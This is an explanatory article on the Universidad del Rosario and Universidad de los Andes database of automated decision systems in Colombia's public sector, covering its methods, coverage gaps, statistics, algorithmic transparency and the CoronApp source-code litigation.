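# Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena's mapping of automated decision systems in Colombia's public sector

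## What is the database, and how was it built?

*Sistemas de decisión automatizada en el sector público colombiano* (Automated decision systems in the Colombian public sector) is an open database of the software that public bodies in Colombia use to make decisions, prepare them or carry them out. The Universidad del Rosario in Bogotá published the first version in June 2023, with 113 systems from 51 public bodies. That September, Juan David Gutiérrez and Sarah Muñoz-Cadena analysed these systems in an article for *GIGAPP Estudios Working Papers*. The database has since moved to the Universidad de los Andes, where it became a repository of public algorithms, a searchable public list of the algorithmic systems that government bodies use. The May 2025 version lists 400 systems.

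Gutiérrez is an associate professor at the School of Government of the Universidad de los Andes and has a doctorate in public policy from Oxford. Muñoz-Cadena was a master's student in the economics of public policy at the Universidad del Rosario when the first version of the dataset came out. The third author, Michelle Castellanos-Sánchez, studied law at the same university. The three have worked together on the project since 2022, according to *Informe de los Repositorios 1.0* (Gutiérrez, Muñoz-Cadena and colleagues, 2025).

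Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2022) undertook the mapping because, as they observed in *Sistemas de decisión automatizada implementados por el Estado Colombiano*, researchers had written case studies of particular Colombian tools, but nobody had mapped and characterised the state's systems as a whole. For example, Flórez Rojas and Vargas Leal (2020), in *El impacto de herramientas de inteligencia artificial*, examined the legal and regulatory implications of three systems that had arrived in Colombia as artificial intelligence (AI) tools. Such studies can examine individual tools in depth, but they don't show how many the state runs or which bodies run them. The government's own lists were also of little help, since together they covered fewer than 30 systems.

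### What counts as an automated decision system

The team used the legal scholar Rashida Richardson's 2022 definition of an automated decision system (ADS). Gutiérrez quotes it in *Sistemas automatizados de toma de decisiones en el sector público colombiano*, a set of slides on the project. Under this definition, an ADS is any system, software or process that uses computation to "aid or replace government decisions, judgments, and/or policy implementation", where this affects people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. Such a system may predict, classify, optimise, identify or recommend.

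Under this definition, an official can still make the final decision. A program that recommends how to rule on a case is an ADS, and so is one that assigns people their turn for a service with no official involved. The definition also does not mention AI. David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez (2023), in *Transparencia algorítmica y Estado Abierto en Colombia* (the journal hyphenates Gutiérrez's name), reserve "AI" for machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. They point out that plain business rules, which are instructions a computer follows in sequence, can automate a decision just as well.

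The team labels this second kind of software robotic process automation (RPA), which carries out routine tasks by following fixed rules and does not learn from data. In the May 2025 version, the team labels every active system, meaning one in operation or on trial, as either AI (225 systems) or RPA (130). There is no third label, so in practice RPA covers any active system that runs on fixed rules.

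Whether a simple chatbot belongs in the database depends on the definition used. A chatbot that offers a menu of questions and returns a stored answer to each makes no decisions or recommendations. It can still qualify under Richardson's definition, which includes the words "policy implementation" and "access", if helping someone apply for a benefit counts as carrying out policy. A chatbot that only gives office hours is much harder to fit under that definition. David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez also cite a narrower description from a Chilean study, which excludes the menu chatbot because it requires an agency to delegate all or part of a decision process to a system that then takes or proposes the decision.

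The team defined automated decision systems broadly enough to include chatbots, which is defensible but has a large effect on the totals. Castellanos Sánchez (2025), in *Caracterización de 125 Chatbots en el Sector Público Colombiano*, counts 125 chatbots among the 400 systems and classes 66% of them as robotic process automation (RPA). A stricter definition that excluded these rule-based bots would remove about 80 entries, a fifth of the list.

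### From working paper to repository

The sources changed from one version to the next. The working paper of September 2022 drew on public information, requests to public bodies and semi-structured interviews with the officials who designed, piloted or ran the systems. Its broad questions covered the systems' purposes, benefits and risks. The authors used this material to compile a first register.

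At the same time, they were trying to build a larger project with the government. They describe this effort in their paper on building the database, chapter 19 (pages 325 to 339) of Belli and Gaspar's *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability* (2023), a volume for that year's United Nations Internet Governance Forum. The directors of GobLab, the university laboratory behind Chile's repository, had advised them to find a government partner. Between February and June 2022, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena met with a national agency, which the chapter does not name, to design the project together. In September the agency wrote to more than 200 public bodies that had said in a government survey the year before that they used AI or RPA. By November, more than 80 had sent details of 203 systems.

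The partnership then stalled. A new national government had taken office in August, and in late November the agency told the researchers that it had to concentrate on the national development plan. A second round of letters never went out. The researchers decided not to use the replies because part of the information was not public and they did not want to publish it without the agency's explicit consent.

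In June 2023, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena published their "Plan B", a database they had started in May 2022 and built entirely from public sources. The September 2023 article presents the results. Both the working paper and the article's abstract, which is on the project's *Publicaciones académicas* page, claim that no earlier study had systematically mapped the Colombian state's use of these systems.

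Later versions draw on a still broader range of sources. *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* (Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) lists those for the 2025 version, which include public documents, replies that the National Planning Department obtained by writing to public bodies, the team's own formal information requests, and direct observation. At the end of the 2023 chapter, the researchers reported that they were again working with the national agency, on a new database for 2024. That agency may have been the Planning Department, though neither text makes the connection.

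| | June 2023 | March 2025 (V2) | May 2025 (V2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 113 | 383 | 400 |
| In operation | 97 | 289 | 306 |
| On trial | 14 | 49 | 49 |
| Suspended or discontinued | 2 | 45 | 45 |
| Variables per system | 40 | 59 | 59 |

The count has kept rising slowly. Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos, the project that now runs the repository, reported more than 400 Colombian systems in 2026, for the first anniversary of its website.

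The counts in some categories also changed between versions. In March 2025 the team placed 233 active systems in the executive branch and 63 in universities and state-owned companies. In May it placed 211 and 102, although the list had grown by only 17 systems. The number at municipal level fell from 42 to 13 over the same two months. Hardly any of this can be real change in government, so the team must have reclassified many systems. Comparisons of shares across versions need to account for this.

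### How a system enters the database

To build the 2023 database, the researchers first searched for information on each system in government data portals, annual management reports, press releases, and the official websites and social media accounts of public bodies. They also checked the websites of the companies that had developed the software. When a public body had worked with a private company, the company tended to say more about the system than the public body did. Of the 307 sources they used, public institutions produced 210 (68%). The rest were 45 press articles, 24 academic publications, 11 documents from multilateral organisations, nine from companies and eight from civil society groups.

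The researchers then checked that each system existed and met their definition. For the 2023 database, they relied on documents, including a system if public sources described it and the description matched the definition. They used 307 sources for 113 systems, an average of fewer than three per system. They excluded tools that anyone can use over the internet, such as ChatGPT, even though Colombian judges had used it in preparing rulings. The database therefore covers systems that public bodies adopted as their own, but not officials' informal use of commercial chatbots.

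The abandoned survey gives an idea of how much this step matters. Of the 203 systems that public bodies reported to the agency in 2022, about 60 were neither AI nor RPA. They included accounting packages, ordinary information systems and antivirus software. The researchers could find no public information on roughly 100 systems. If those two groups do not overlap, only about 40 of the 203 would have met the standard of the 2023 database. The researchers concede, in a footnote to the revised chapter in the 2025 edition of Belli and Gaspar, that defining an algorithm and deciding which ones a public body should report is no minor matter. They cite a study of France's public registers that reached the same conclusion.

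Coding came next. The 40 variables fall into five groups:

- basic information, such as the system's name, the public body, the main objectives and the current status;
- the data the system needs, including whether it uses personal data;
- who carried out the project, who paid for it and how much;
- classifications by government function, sector, type of task, stage of the policy cycle and potential contribution to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals;
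- the sources behind the entry.

The first three groups mostly required looking up information, while the fourth required judgement. The three researchers met every week to discuss the variables one by one. The chapter gives no figure for how often they disagreed, so readers cannot tell how reliable the classifications are.

The database uses three classifications. COFOG, the standard international scheme for government functions, sorts public bodies by what they do, which makes it easy to compare countries. But a single body may have several functions. The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce counts as "economic affairs" under COFOG, yet some of its functions are judicial, so a system that supports those would be put under the wrong heading. The researchers therefore also classified the systems themselves by sector, using a list from the Inter-American Development Bank, and by task,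 using the OECD's list of seven types. One system can have several tasks, so the task figures add up to more than the number of systems.

The researchers marked a field "not available" when they found no public information for it. According to Gutiérrez, this happened in 10% of the fields, or about 450 across 113 systems and 40 variables. The missing information tends to be the funder, the cost, the unit in charge and the results. A system with blanks in these fields may still have cost money or been evaluated.

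Some of these fields were hard to fill, including cost. Colombian law requires public bodies to register their contracts in an electronic procurement system, SECOP, so the cost of an ADS should be recorded there. The researchers searched SECOP for the names of the systems and for terms such as "chatbot", "algorithm" and "machine learning", but found information on only seven of the 111 active systems.

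Chatico, the virtual assistant of Bogotá's city government, is a good example of an entry. IRCAI's *Chatico*, a page in an online collection that the AI research centre runs with UNESCO, includes a summary drawn from the 2023 database. For the first group of variables, it lists a name, a public body (the Alcaldía Mayor, or mayor's office) and an objective, which is to give residents information about city services and campaigns at any hour. Chatico answers questions about schools, transport, public health and SISBEN, the register Colombia uses to target social programmes. Residents can reach it through WhatsApp and other channels, and can also use it to vote in the city's participatory budgets and on "Causas Ciudadanas", proposals for civic initiatives.

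Chatico's task and public body are fairly simple to code. Its task is interaction support, the OECD category that includes chatbots, and its public body is the city of Bogotá. The researchers' 2023 statistics count all the secretariats of the mayor's office as one body, so a second system from another secretariat would increase the number of systems but leave the number of bodies at 51. Choosing between AI and RPA is less simple because it depends on how public sources describe the technology. IRCAI describes Chatico as AI-powered and as learning from its conversations with users.

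Chatico also fits the definition more clearly than a menu of stored answers would, because people use it to find social assistance and to vote on how the city spends money. Both uses are policy implementation in the ordinary sense.

### What the database misses

The obvious benchmark for the database's coverage is FURAG, the survey that prompted the project. Colombian public bodies use this form to report on their management every year. In 2021, 2,939 bodies filled it in, and 233 of them (8%) said they used AI or RPA. Of those, 172 reported AI and 116 reported RPA, including 55 that reported both. The 2023 database covers 51 bodies, so the researchers appear to have found little more than a fifth of the users.

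That comparison is not very reliable. The 233 bodies were self-reported, and the survey's glossary did not define AI or RPA, terms that the chapter in Belli and Gaspar describes as uncommon among Colombian officials. The authors expected that some of the bodies answering "yes" had neither, and the accounting packages and antivirus programs reported in 2022 confirmed this. So 233 is probably too high. The 51 is too low, because it leaves out every body whose systems had left no public trace and counts Bogotá's secretariats as one. The first figure is from 2021 and the second from June 2023. The chapter also does not match the two lists by name, so some of the 51 may not be among the 233.

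Both the survey and the database indicate that more software was in use than anyone had listed. The best evidence is the roughly 100 reported systems without public documentation. Some of them may not have qualified as ADS, but it would be surprising if none did.

The database probably undercounts security systems the most. The authors think it very likely that they will never obtain information on some national security and defence systems, because the existence of those systems is confidential. Gutiérrez lists policing as well as security among the undercounted uses. The 2025 version draws on a wider range of sources, but defence bodies account for only about 1% of its active systems, which Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute to confidentiality and legal secrecy. Formal information requests are of little use when the law allows a body to refuse them. The small number of entries is therefore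 almost no guide to how much the armed forces and the police rely on such software.

The database's dependence on public information also affects comparisons over time. The list grew from 113 systems in June 2023 to 400 in May 2025, but the start dates in the 2025 version show that use grew more slowly than that. Of the 306 systems in operation, 198 had begun by the end of 2022, before the first database came out. Even if all 113 original systems were among those 198, the 2023 database missed at least 85 that were already running.

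Better sources probably explain much of this late discovery. The Planning Department's letters and the team's own requests could uncover systems that no website mentioned. Direct observation presumably helps most with chatbots, since anyone can check an agency's website for one. Chatbots make up most of the latest additions. The March 2025 report counts 100 active chatbots, and the yearly figures in the chart that accompanies the May version add up to 116, while the whole list grew by only 17.

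Some of the rise is real growth. In the 2025 version, 108 of the systems still in operation started in 2023 or later, 30 of them in the first months of 2025. The chart of start years undercounts launches, however, because it leaves out the 45 systems that public bodies have suspended or discontinued.

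## What systems did it find, and what are they for?

Nearly all the systems in the 2023 database were in use, with 97 in operation and 14 on trial. The statistics in Belli and Gaspar cover these 111 systems. Executive bodies had 93% of them, the judiciary had 4%, and the oversight bodies that audit and discipline other public bodies had 3%, while Congress had none. National bodies had 82 of the systems, and municipal, district and departmental bodies had the other 29.

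Almost half of these systems served the justice, education or environment sector. Gutiérrez, who also classified the systems by stage of the policy cycle, reports that most helped carry out existing policies. This is roughly what one would expect from a definition that includes "policy implementation".

Chile's repository, the model for the Colombian one, had a different mix of sectors. In Colombia, 32% of the systems belonged to bodies concerned with economic affairs, 23% to general public services and 19% to education. Among Chile's 75 systems, health came first with 25%, followed by economic affairs with 24% and public order with 12%. These rankings are fragile, since only about one system separates first and second place in Chile. Still, health is strikingly absent from Colombia's top three, and health bodies account for only 7% of active systems in the 2025 version of the Colombian repository.

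### Who runs the 355 active systems

By May 2025 the team had found 355 active systems in 166 public bodies. That is about two per body, the same as in 2023, so the list grew mainly because the team found more bodies using such software.

The executive branch has 211 of the systems (59%), and universities and state-owned companies have 102 (29%). Oversight bodies have 22, the judiciary eight, and electoral and autonomous bodies six each. The executive's share was 93% in 2023, but the categories have changed since then. The 2023 figures had no separate heading for universities and state-owned companies, although the database included state-owned utilities. In the 2025 version, the executive, universities and state-owned companies together make up 88%, which is close to the old figure.

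Colombia's Congress still has no entries. Gutiérrez and colleagues contrast this with the ten AI systems they found in legislative bodies in Brazil, the three in Chile and the one in El Salvador.

More than half of the oversight systems come from the Directorate of Information, Analysis and Immediate Reaction (DIARI), a data unit inside the Office of the Comptroller General, which audits public spending. A 2019 decree created DIARI, and the unit started 12 systems in 2020. All other oversight bodies together have ten. Gutiérrez and colleagues count the 12 but don't name them or describe what each does.

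National bodies run 229 of the 355 systems (65%). Of the other 126, Bogotá has 40, other cities with special district status have 37, departments have 36 and ordinary municipalities have 13. Colombia has more than 1,000 municipalities, so the database has almost nothing on most local governments.

The local systems also cluster around the largest cities. The department of Cundinamarca has 45, Antioquia (which includes Medellín) 32 and Valle del Cauca (which includes Cali) 11. Together they have 70% of the 126 subnational systems. The Cundinamarca figure must include Bogotá's 40, because otherwise the departments would add up to more than that total. The team found no local systems in the Amazon region or in large parts of the Orinoco and Pacific regions. People there still deal with national systems, and a search of public sources is more likely to miss systems in small town halls that publish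 little online.

### Did adoption slow down after 2022?

Of the 306 systems now in operation, public bodies started seven in 2016 or earlier and 26 from 2017 to 2019. The number started each year jumped from 11 in 2019 to 58 in 2020. The Comptroller's unit accounts for part of this jump, and the pandemic probably accounts for some of the rest. One well-known system from this period was CoronApp, the government's Covid-19 app, which Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez chose as a case study.

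Gutiérrez and colleagues call 2020 to 2022 a period of "accelerated expansion" and 2023 to 2024 a slowdown. Of the systems now in operation, an average of 55 a year began in the first period and 39 a year in the second. Readers can also use their charts to separate national from subnational bodies. The table's totals are slightly higher because they include pilots.

| Start year | Systems still active in May 2025 | National bodies | Subnational bodies |
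|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 62 | 55 | 7 |
| 2021 | 64 | 45 | 19 |
| 2022 | 72 | 45 | 27 |
| 2023 | 34 | 21 | 13 |
| 2024 | 59 | 28 | 31 |
| 2025 (to May) | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The slowdown is mostly national. National bodies started about 48 systems a year from 2020 to 2022 and about half as many in the next two years. Gutiérrez and colleagues write that adoption slowed at both levels, but subnational bodies started more systems in 2024 than in any earlier year.

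The drop from 55 to 39 new systems a year may simply reflect newer systems that the team has not found yet. The 2023 database lacked at least 43% of the systems now known to have been running by the end of 2022. If the team missed about three in ten of the systems that started in 2023 and 2024, that would explain the whole drop. That rate is plausible, even though the 2025 version had better sources.

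The chatbot figures also suggest a delay in discovering new systems. New chatbots are easy to find, whereas a program that sorts case files may go unnoticed until someone mentions it in an annual report. With such a delay, the number of recent chatbots should hold up while the number of other recent systems falls. The charts appear to show this pattern, with 26 chatbots dating from 2024 and 27 from the first months of 2025, compared with an average of about 13 a year in 2020 to 2022. All other systems fell from about 53 a year over the same period to 18 in 2023 and 33 in 2024. However, public bodies may simply have become keener on chatbots after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

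Two things suggest that some of the slowdown is real. Late discovery should lower the counts most in the most recent years, yet 2023 has far fewer systems than 2024. The charts also omit the 45 suspended or discontinued systems, and if most of those were older, the peak of 2020 to 2022 was higher than the charts show. Late discovery probably exaggerates the slowdown, but the dip in 2023 looks real. That was the first full year of a new national government, which may have contributed.

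Gutiérrez and colleagues also suggest that adoption in 2025 could approach its 2020 to 2022 level if it continued at the same pace. That projection deserves some caution because nearly all of the 30 systems it is based on appear to be chatbots.

### How many are AI, and how many are chatbots?

AI accounts for 63% of the active systems and RPA for 37%. RPA's share rose slightly between March and May 2025, as the number of active AI systems grew by five and the number of RPA systems by 12. The English summary of the May version nevertheless describes all 17 additions as "AI tools".

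The published chatbot figures need correcting. The English text of the May report, an edited machine translation, gives six active chatbots, of which 77.86% use RPA and 33.62% use AI, which adds up to more than 100%. The accompanying chart shows 77 RPA chatbots and 39 AI chatbots, 116 in all, and 39 is 33.62% of 116. The "6" is therefore almost certainly a 116 missing its first two digits, and the RPA share should be 66.38%. The March report by Gutiérrez and colleagues, in Spanish, gives almost the same split, 66% RPA and 34% AI, for the 100 chatbots active then. The count of 125 chatbots in the full list of 400 also fits if nine are no longer active.

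About a third of the active systems are chatbots, most of which follow fixed rules rather than use AI. Of the other 239 systems, 78% use AI.

The AI chatbots are catching up with RPA, which still led in 2024 and early 2025. The chart appears to place about half of all the AI chatbots in that period.

### What the systems are for

The 2025 version classifies systems in four ways, by public body, sector, technical task and government process. One example is the "Chatbot electoral" of the Registraduría Nacional, the body that organises Colombia's elections. According to Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos, the chatbot is meant to widen access to electoral information and lower the barriers to taking part. On a plain reading of the categories, its owner would fall under general public services, its sector would be citizen participation, its task would be interaction support, and the process it helps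 with would be public services and engagement.

Public bodies concerned with economic affairs have 105 of the active systems (30%), followed by those concerned with general public services (16%), education (12%), social protection (10%) and public order (9%). The figure for general public services is doubtful, because it was 25% in March and the shares published in May add up to only about 91%. Adding the missing nine points would bring it back to 25%.

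The sector served by the most systems is justice (55), followed by government management (40), education (34), communication and information (29), the environment (28) and health (25). Those with the fewest include climate change (three), gender or diversity (two) and aquaculture (one).

The judicial branch has only eight active systems, so at least 47 of the 55 systems in the justice sector must belong to other state bodies. A count of the courts' own software would have missed most of the automation in this sector, which shows why the team classified systems as well as bodies.

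Relati 3.0, a recent example of software for legal work, uses generative AI to search the case law of the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the tribunal that tries crimes from Colombia's armed conflict. The tribunal's case-law office developed it. The tool can affect which precedents a judge sees, although it does not rule on cases.

Justice, education and the environment now make up 33% of active systems, down from almost half in 2023. The list is more varied because the researchers searched more widely, though reclassification may explain some of the change.

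Only 23 of the active systems (6%) serve citizen security. In the project's other repository, which covers public-sector AI systems across Latin America and the Caribbean, citizen security is the largest sector, with 163 of the 721 systems in operation (23%), according to Gutiérrez (2026) in *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados*. The comparison is uneven because the regional list excludes RPA, but even if all 23 Colombian security systems used AI, they would be only 10% of the country's active AI systems. Either Colombian police forces and city governments use less of this software than their neighbours, or they disclose less about it, which is plausible given the secrecy around security systems.

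**The technical task.** The OECD's categories describe what the software produces. Recognition sorts data such as text or images into categories, event detection spots patterns or anomalies, and goal-driven optimisation searches for the best solution to a given problem, such as how to assign appointments. Many systems do several of these.

| Task | 2023 (111 systems) | May 2025 (355 systems) |
|---|---|---|
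| Recognition | 71 (64%) | 188 (53%) |
| Interaction support | 24 (22%) | 128 (36%) |
| Event detection | 54 (49%) | 118 (33%) |
| Forecasting | 29 (26%) | 77 (22%) |
| Goal-driven optimisation | 38 (34%) | 76 (21%) |
| Reasoning with knowledge structures | 9 (8%) | 30 (8%) |
| Personalisation | 4 (4%) | 8 (2%) |

Interaction support, the category for chatbots, rose from fifth place to second and was the only task whose share clearly grew. One such system is EBA, a virtual assistant that Bogotá's state-owned water and sewerage company offers its customers at any hour. The database includes state-owned companies like this one as well as ministries and courts.

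The team classified the systems by the government process they support, using a scheme from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Public services and engagement make up the largest group, with 39% of active systems. Enforcement accounts for 23%, including software that recognises people or objects, supports inspections or predicts violations. Internal management accounts for 19%, and policy analysis and monitoring for 17%. Only 2.5%, or nine systems, are used for decisions on benefits.

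Public services is the most common purpose in the database, but that ranking depends on the simplest software included, the 77 rule-based chatbots. All of them probably fall under public services. If so, removing them would cut that category's share to about 22% and raise enforcement's to about 29%, making enforcement the most common purpose. Enforcement also ranked first in the regional repository, which covers only AI. In May 2025, it accounted for 41% of the systems there, and public services for 25%.

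Benefit systems can be important even though there are few of them. The database counts each system once, whether it answers questions about opening hours or helps decide which households receive a subsidy. It doesn't measure how many people a system affects or how much a wrong answer would harm them.

Most of the software works out of public view. Officials or other public bodies use 233 of the systems (66%), citizens use 143 (40%) and businesses use 29 (8%), with some overlap. A resident of Bogotá may well know Chatico or EBA, but is much less likely to have heard of a program that flags contracts for an auditor.

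Systems also leave the active list. One was active in June 2023, but the public body suspended it that November after an internal audit, according to the later edition of Belli and Gaspar.

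## How much can the public learn about these systems?

Gutiérrez and his co-authors judge the state's openness by meaningful transparency. They begin with algorithmic transparency, the availability of information that lets outsiders know how an algorithmic system works and judge its performance. To decide how much information is enough, David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez use Brauneis and Goodman's distinction between perfect transparency, which is complete knowledge of an algorithm's rules and of how its makers built and validated it, and meaningful transparency, which is knowing enough to approve or disapprove of the algorithm's performance.

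A public body can meet the second standard without publishing every line of code, but even extensive disclosure falls short if readers cannot tell from it whether the system works. David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez treat transparency as a matter of degree and suggest that public bodies should disclose more about riskier systems. They list 61 questions that a body could answer about a system. Some concern its design, such as whether anyone considered a solution without technology. Others concern its use, such as its margin of error and whether officials can overrule it.

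Public bodies can disclose information proactively, by publishing it without being asked (in a repository, for instance), or reactively, by answering a request. The constitution and the 2014 transparency law (Law 1712) allow anyone in Colombia to make such a request. But people rarely ask about a system they have never heard of, so reactive disclosure depends a good deal on proactive disclosure.

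### The government's own repositories

By 2023 the national government had set up three online repositories.

| Repository | Run by | Entries | Online in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard for the ethical framework on AI | Administrative Department of the Presidency | 6 | No, offline since May |
| Open data portal | Ministry of Information and Communications Technologies | 16 | Yes |
| AI innovation exercises | Same ministry | 6 | Yes |

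The three lists together had 28 entries, but some systems appeared on more than one list, so they covered fewer than 28 distinct systems. At the time, the researchers had found 113 systems using only public sources.

The dashboard tied with one of the ministry's lists for the fewest entries, but the dashboard's entries were the most useful. They listed each system's cost, funding source and target population, and the name and email address of the person in charge. Public bodies entered the information themselves, using a 37-page manual, and registered only six systems in more than a year.

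In early 2023 the government of President Gustavo Petro abolished the presidential office that supported the dashboard, and in May the data went offline. A former official, who asked not to be named, told the researchers that the government had not renewed its licence for Power BI, the Microsoft service that displayed the data. This is one person's account, though it fits the timing. If it is right, the public lost the best of the three repositories through neglect rather than a decision to keep the information secret.

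A presidential directive of March 2021 imposed transparency duties on AI projects in Colombia's national executive. A decree of July 2022 extended the same duties to public administration at every level, but few public bodies seem to have acted on them.

### Which facts are missing?

Gutiérrez found cost information for only 30% of the systems in the 2023 database and no information on results for most of them, although only 10% of the database's fields were empty overall. The 2025 version has similar gaps. The table covers its 355 active systems.

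| Public information on | Found | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | 46 (13%) | 309 |
| Cost | 99 (28%) | 256 |
| Procurement | 48 (14%) | 307 |
| Results | 103 (29%) | 252 |

Gutiérrez and colleagues report that 73.0% of systems have no information on results, and that the public body itself reported results for 22.9%. Those percentages fit a total of 345 systems, but the counts in their chart add up to more than that, so 355 is the better total. The corrected figures are 252 systems (71%) with no information on results and 79 (22%) with results reported by the public body.

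That leaves at most 24 systems whose results anyone else has described. Some of these descriptions may come from developers or project partners, who have an interest in a good result. Independent evidence on whether the software works is therefore very rare. Even the 79 self-reports may contain little evidence of whether it works, since a press release about the number of queries a chatbot has answered could count as information on results.

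The low share of empty fields doesn't contradict this, because it counts every field equally. An entry with 40 variables could lack the funder, the cost, the responsible unit and the results and still be 90% complete. Many of the other fields are unlikely to be empty because they hold a name, a public body, or a classification that the researchers themselves assigned.

Gutiérrez reaches much the same conclusion in *Algorithmic transparency of automated decision-making systems*. Public sources were enough to document the basic features of most of the 113 systems, but they contained very little on what data the systems used, how they performed, what they cost, how the state had bought them, or whether the software was proprietary. Gutiérrez considers this insufficient to hold the government to account. That is hard to dispute under the standard of meaningful transparency, because nobody can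 approve or disapprove of a system's performance without knowing its results.

The missing procurement records are harder to interpret. A body that writes its own software may have no contract to register, so some of the 307 gaps could be legitimate. That would not explain the missing costs, because in-house software also takes staff time and money. The share of systems with a procurement record rose from 6% in 2023 to 14% in 2025.

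Public information about these systems is also limited outside Colombia. By 2026 Gutiérrez had counted 83 repositories of public algorithms around the world, 75 of them active. They most often give a system's name, its purpose and the unit responsible for it. According to Gutiérrez, they provide little or no information about costs, procurement, audits, results and effects.

### Why the true rates are probably lower

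These percentages cover only the systems that the researchers found, which are likely better documented than the rest. In 2023 a system could enter the database only if it had left some public trace. A public body that announces a new tool in a press release may also mention its price, but if a body discloses nothing about a tool, the missing information isn't counted. The database therefore probably makes the state as a whole look more open than it is.

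The size of this effect depends on how many systems remain hidden, which nobody knows. Suppose Colombia had another 100 active systems with no public information, about as many as turned up in the abandoned 2022 survey. The share with a known cost would then fall from 28% to 22%, and the share with any information on results from 29% to 23%.

The effect should be weaker in the 2025 version because its wider range of sources could also bring in systems with no public trace, which are then listed with most of their public information missing. This may be why the share of systems with a known cost did not rise between 2023 (30%) and 2025 (28%), so those two figures do not show that the government had become more secretive.

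### Personal data and secrecy by law

The share of systems that handle personal data rose from 58% in 2023 to 69% in 2025, or 244 of the 355 active systems. The rise may be due more to the wider search than to any change in what public bodies do. The 2025 version also classifies every active system as "yes" or "no", with no "unknown" category. Public bodies disclose so little about their data that the researchers presumably had to infer some of these answers from what a system does.

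When a system uses people's personal data, they have a stronger claim to know how it works. But public bodies can cite the privacy of that data as a reason to disclose less.

Sometimes the law requires secrecy. Article 70 of Law 2294 of 2023 concerns the Universal Income Register, which the government is to use to decide who qualifies for social programmes. Under this article, the algorithm that estimates household income is confidential, and so is all the information in the register and in a related register of households. Gutiérrez calls this "opacity by legal mandate". The article also lets the government set a date after which the income register will be the only instrument for targeting subsidies and other social benefits.

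Some secrecy may be justified, because families' records need protection and households that knew exactly how the algorithm worked might adjust their answers to qualify. David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez acknowledge the general risk of such manipulation. But the provision covers the whole algorithm, which contains no family's records, and a household that loses a subsidy has good reason to ask which factors counted against it. The provision doesn't mention evaluations, so the government could arguably still publish how often the algorithm gets incomes wrong, which would make the system somewhat more transparent.

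### CoronApp and the limits of asking

CoronApp, the government's Covid-19 app, is an example of how reactive disclosure can work. Downloading it was voluntary in principle, but for some months the government required certain workers to use it to report their own and their families' health.

On 6 August 2020 a citizen, Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía, asked the National Digital Agency for the app's source code and a record of the changes to it. Source code is the instructions that programmers write, and it is separate from the database of users' answers. The agency refused in October and again in November. In December Upegui filed a *tutela*, a court action that Colombians can use to protect their fundamental rights.

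The agency and the National Institute of Health, which held the copyright, gave several reasons for refusing:

- The code still had weaknesses, which attackers could use to reach the personal data of millions of users or to clone the app.
- The app was still changing, so its code was not a finished product.
- The software was protected by copyright.
- An attack could harm public health and national security, because the app was an official source of information on the pandemic.

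Upegui answered that the request did not include anyone's personal data, and that a criminal could clone an app without its code by imitating its appearance. The app had also been in use for months, so the agency could hardly treat it as a draft. Other countries had already published the code of similar apps.

Two courts sided with the state in early 2021. The first judge found it unclear whether publication would put data at risk, and concluded that such a technical matter required caution. The appeal court asked its own technical staff, who reported that the code contained no personal data but that publishing it might expose unknown or unfixed flaws. This was the state's best argument, since attackers can also read published code. Upegui thought that scientists and civil society could read it too, and help to improve the app.

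The promise to publish a finished version was not kept. By the end of 2021, CoronApp had become another app, Minsalud Digital. The health ministry, which had taken over the copyright, then told the Constitutional Court that it did not intend to publish either app's code.

The Court decided for Upegui on 26 February 2025. Under the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025), a public body that withholds information has to prove that it may do so. It must have a legitimate aim, rely on an exception in the transparency law, and show that disclosure would cause present, probable and specific harm that outweighs the public interest in knowing. The authorities had not properly identified the legal basis for secrecy or proved such harm. They could have protected users' data in other ways, such as storing it separately and controlling access with passwords. The Court also criticised the lower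 judges for accepting technical doubt as a reason to refuse, when the law favours disclosure.

According to the law firm OlarteMoure's *Algorithmic transparency* (2025), the Court ordered the release of CoronApp's code but did not require the state to publish all its code. A meaningful explanation of a system may be more appropriate where publication would create disproportionate risks to national security or reveal trade secrets. In *From black box to glass box*, Peña Valenzuela (2025) interprets the ruling to mean that the state should publish the code if it can. Otherwise, it should still give some access, even if restricted, and explain in simple language how the system reaches a result.

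Upegui won on the principle, but the case took more than four and a half years, and the app had been out of use for three of those years. The Court found that the refusal had prevented timely public scrutiny.

David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez describe two other disputes in which outsiders demanded information. In 2022 civil society groups asked for independent, public audits of the software that tallies election results. An outside firm audited it, but confidentiality clauses covered the findings. A company from the same corporate group as one of the developers did another audit, which also stayed private. Before the second round of the presidential election, the Registraduría refused a request from Petro, then a candidate, for a technical audit of one of the programs.

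The other dispute was over BETTO, a tool the Colombian Family Welfare Institute used to rank organisations that applied to run childcare services. In 2021 groups of community childcare workers protested that the rankings were opaque and had wrongly shut them out of contracts. The institute stopped using BETTO in November 2023, after an internal audit found that people could frequently alter the system and that its selections did not match the official quality criteria. The protests appear to have contributed to the audit, although the institute took two years to act. BETTO is almost certainly the system that left the database's active list in November 2023.

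### What public bodies must publish now

The CoronApp ruling also led to new rules on proactive disclosure. The Court gave the National Digital Agency, the inspector general's office (Procuraduría General de la Nación) and the ombudsman's office (Defensoría del Pueblo) six months to set minimum standards. The last two responded with *Directiva Conjunta No. 007*, dated 30 September 2025. Its definitions of proactive and reactive transparency come from a report that Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024) wrote for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence.

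The directive applies to every body that the transparency law covers, including private organisations that perform public functions. Each must publish nine facts about every system on its own website and update them yearly:

- the system's name, purpose, role in the body's work and current status;
- whether it uses personal data, and what types of data it processes;
- who developed it;
- whom to contact with objections, and whom to contact with questions.

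This list omits cost, funding and results. The first seven items are largely the kind of information the researchers could already find, so full compliance would reveal many unknown systems without closing the most serious gaps in the database. The contact for objections may be the most useful addition, because it gives people someone to turn to when a system affects them.

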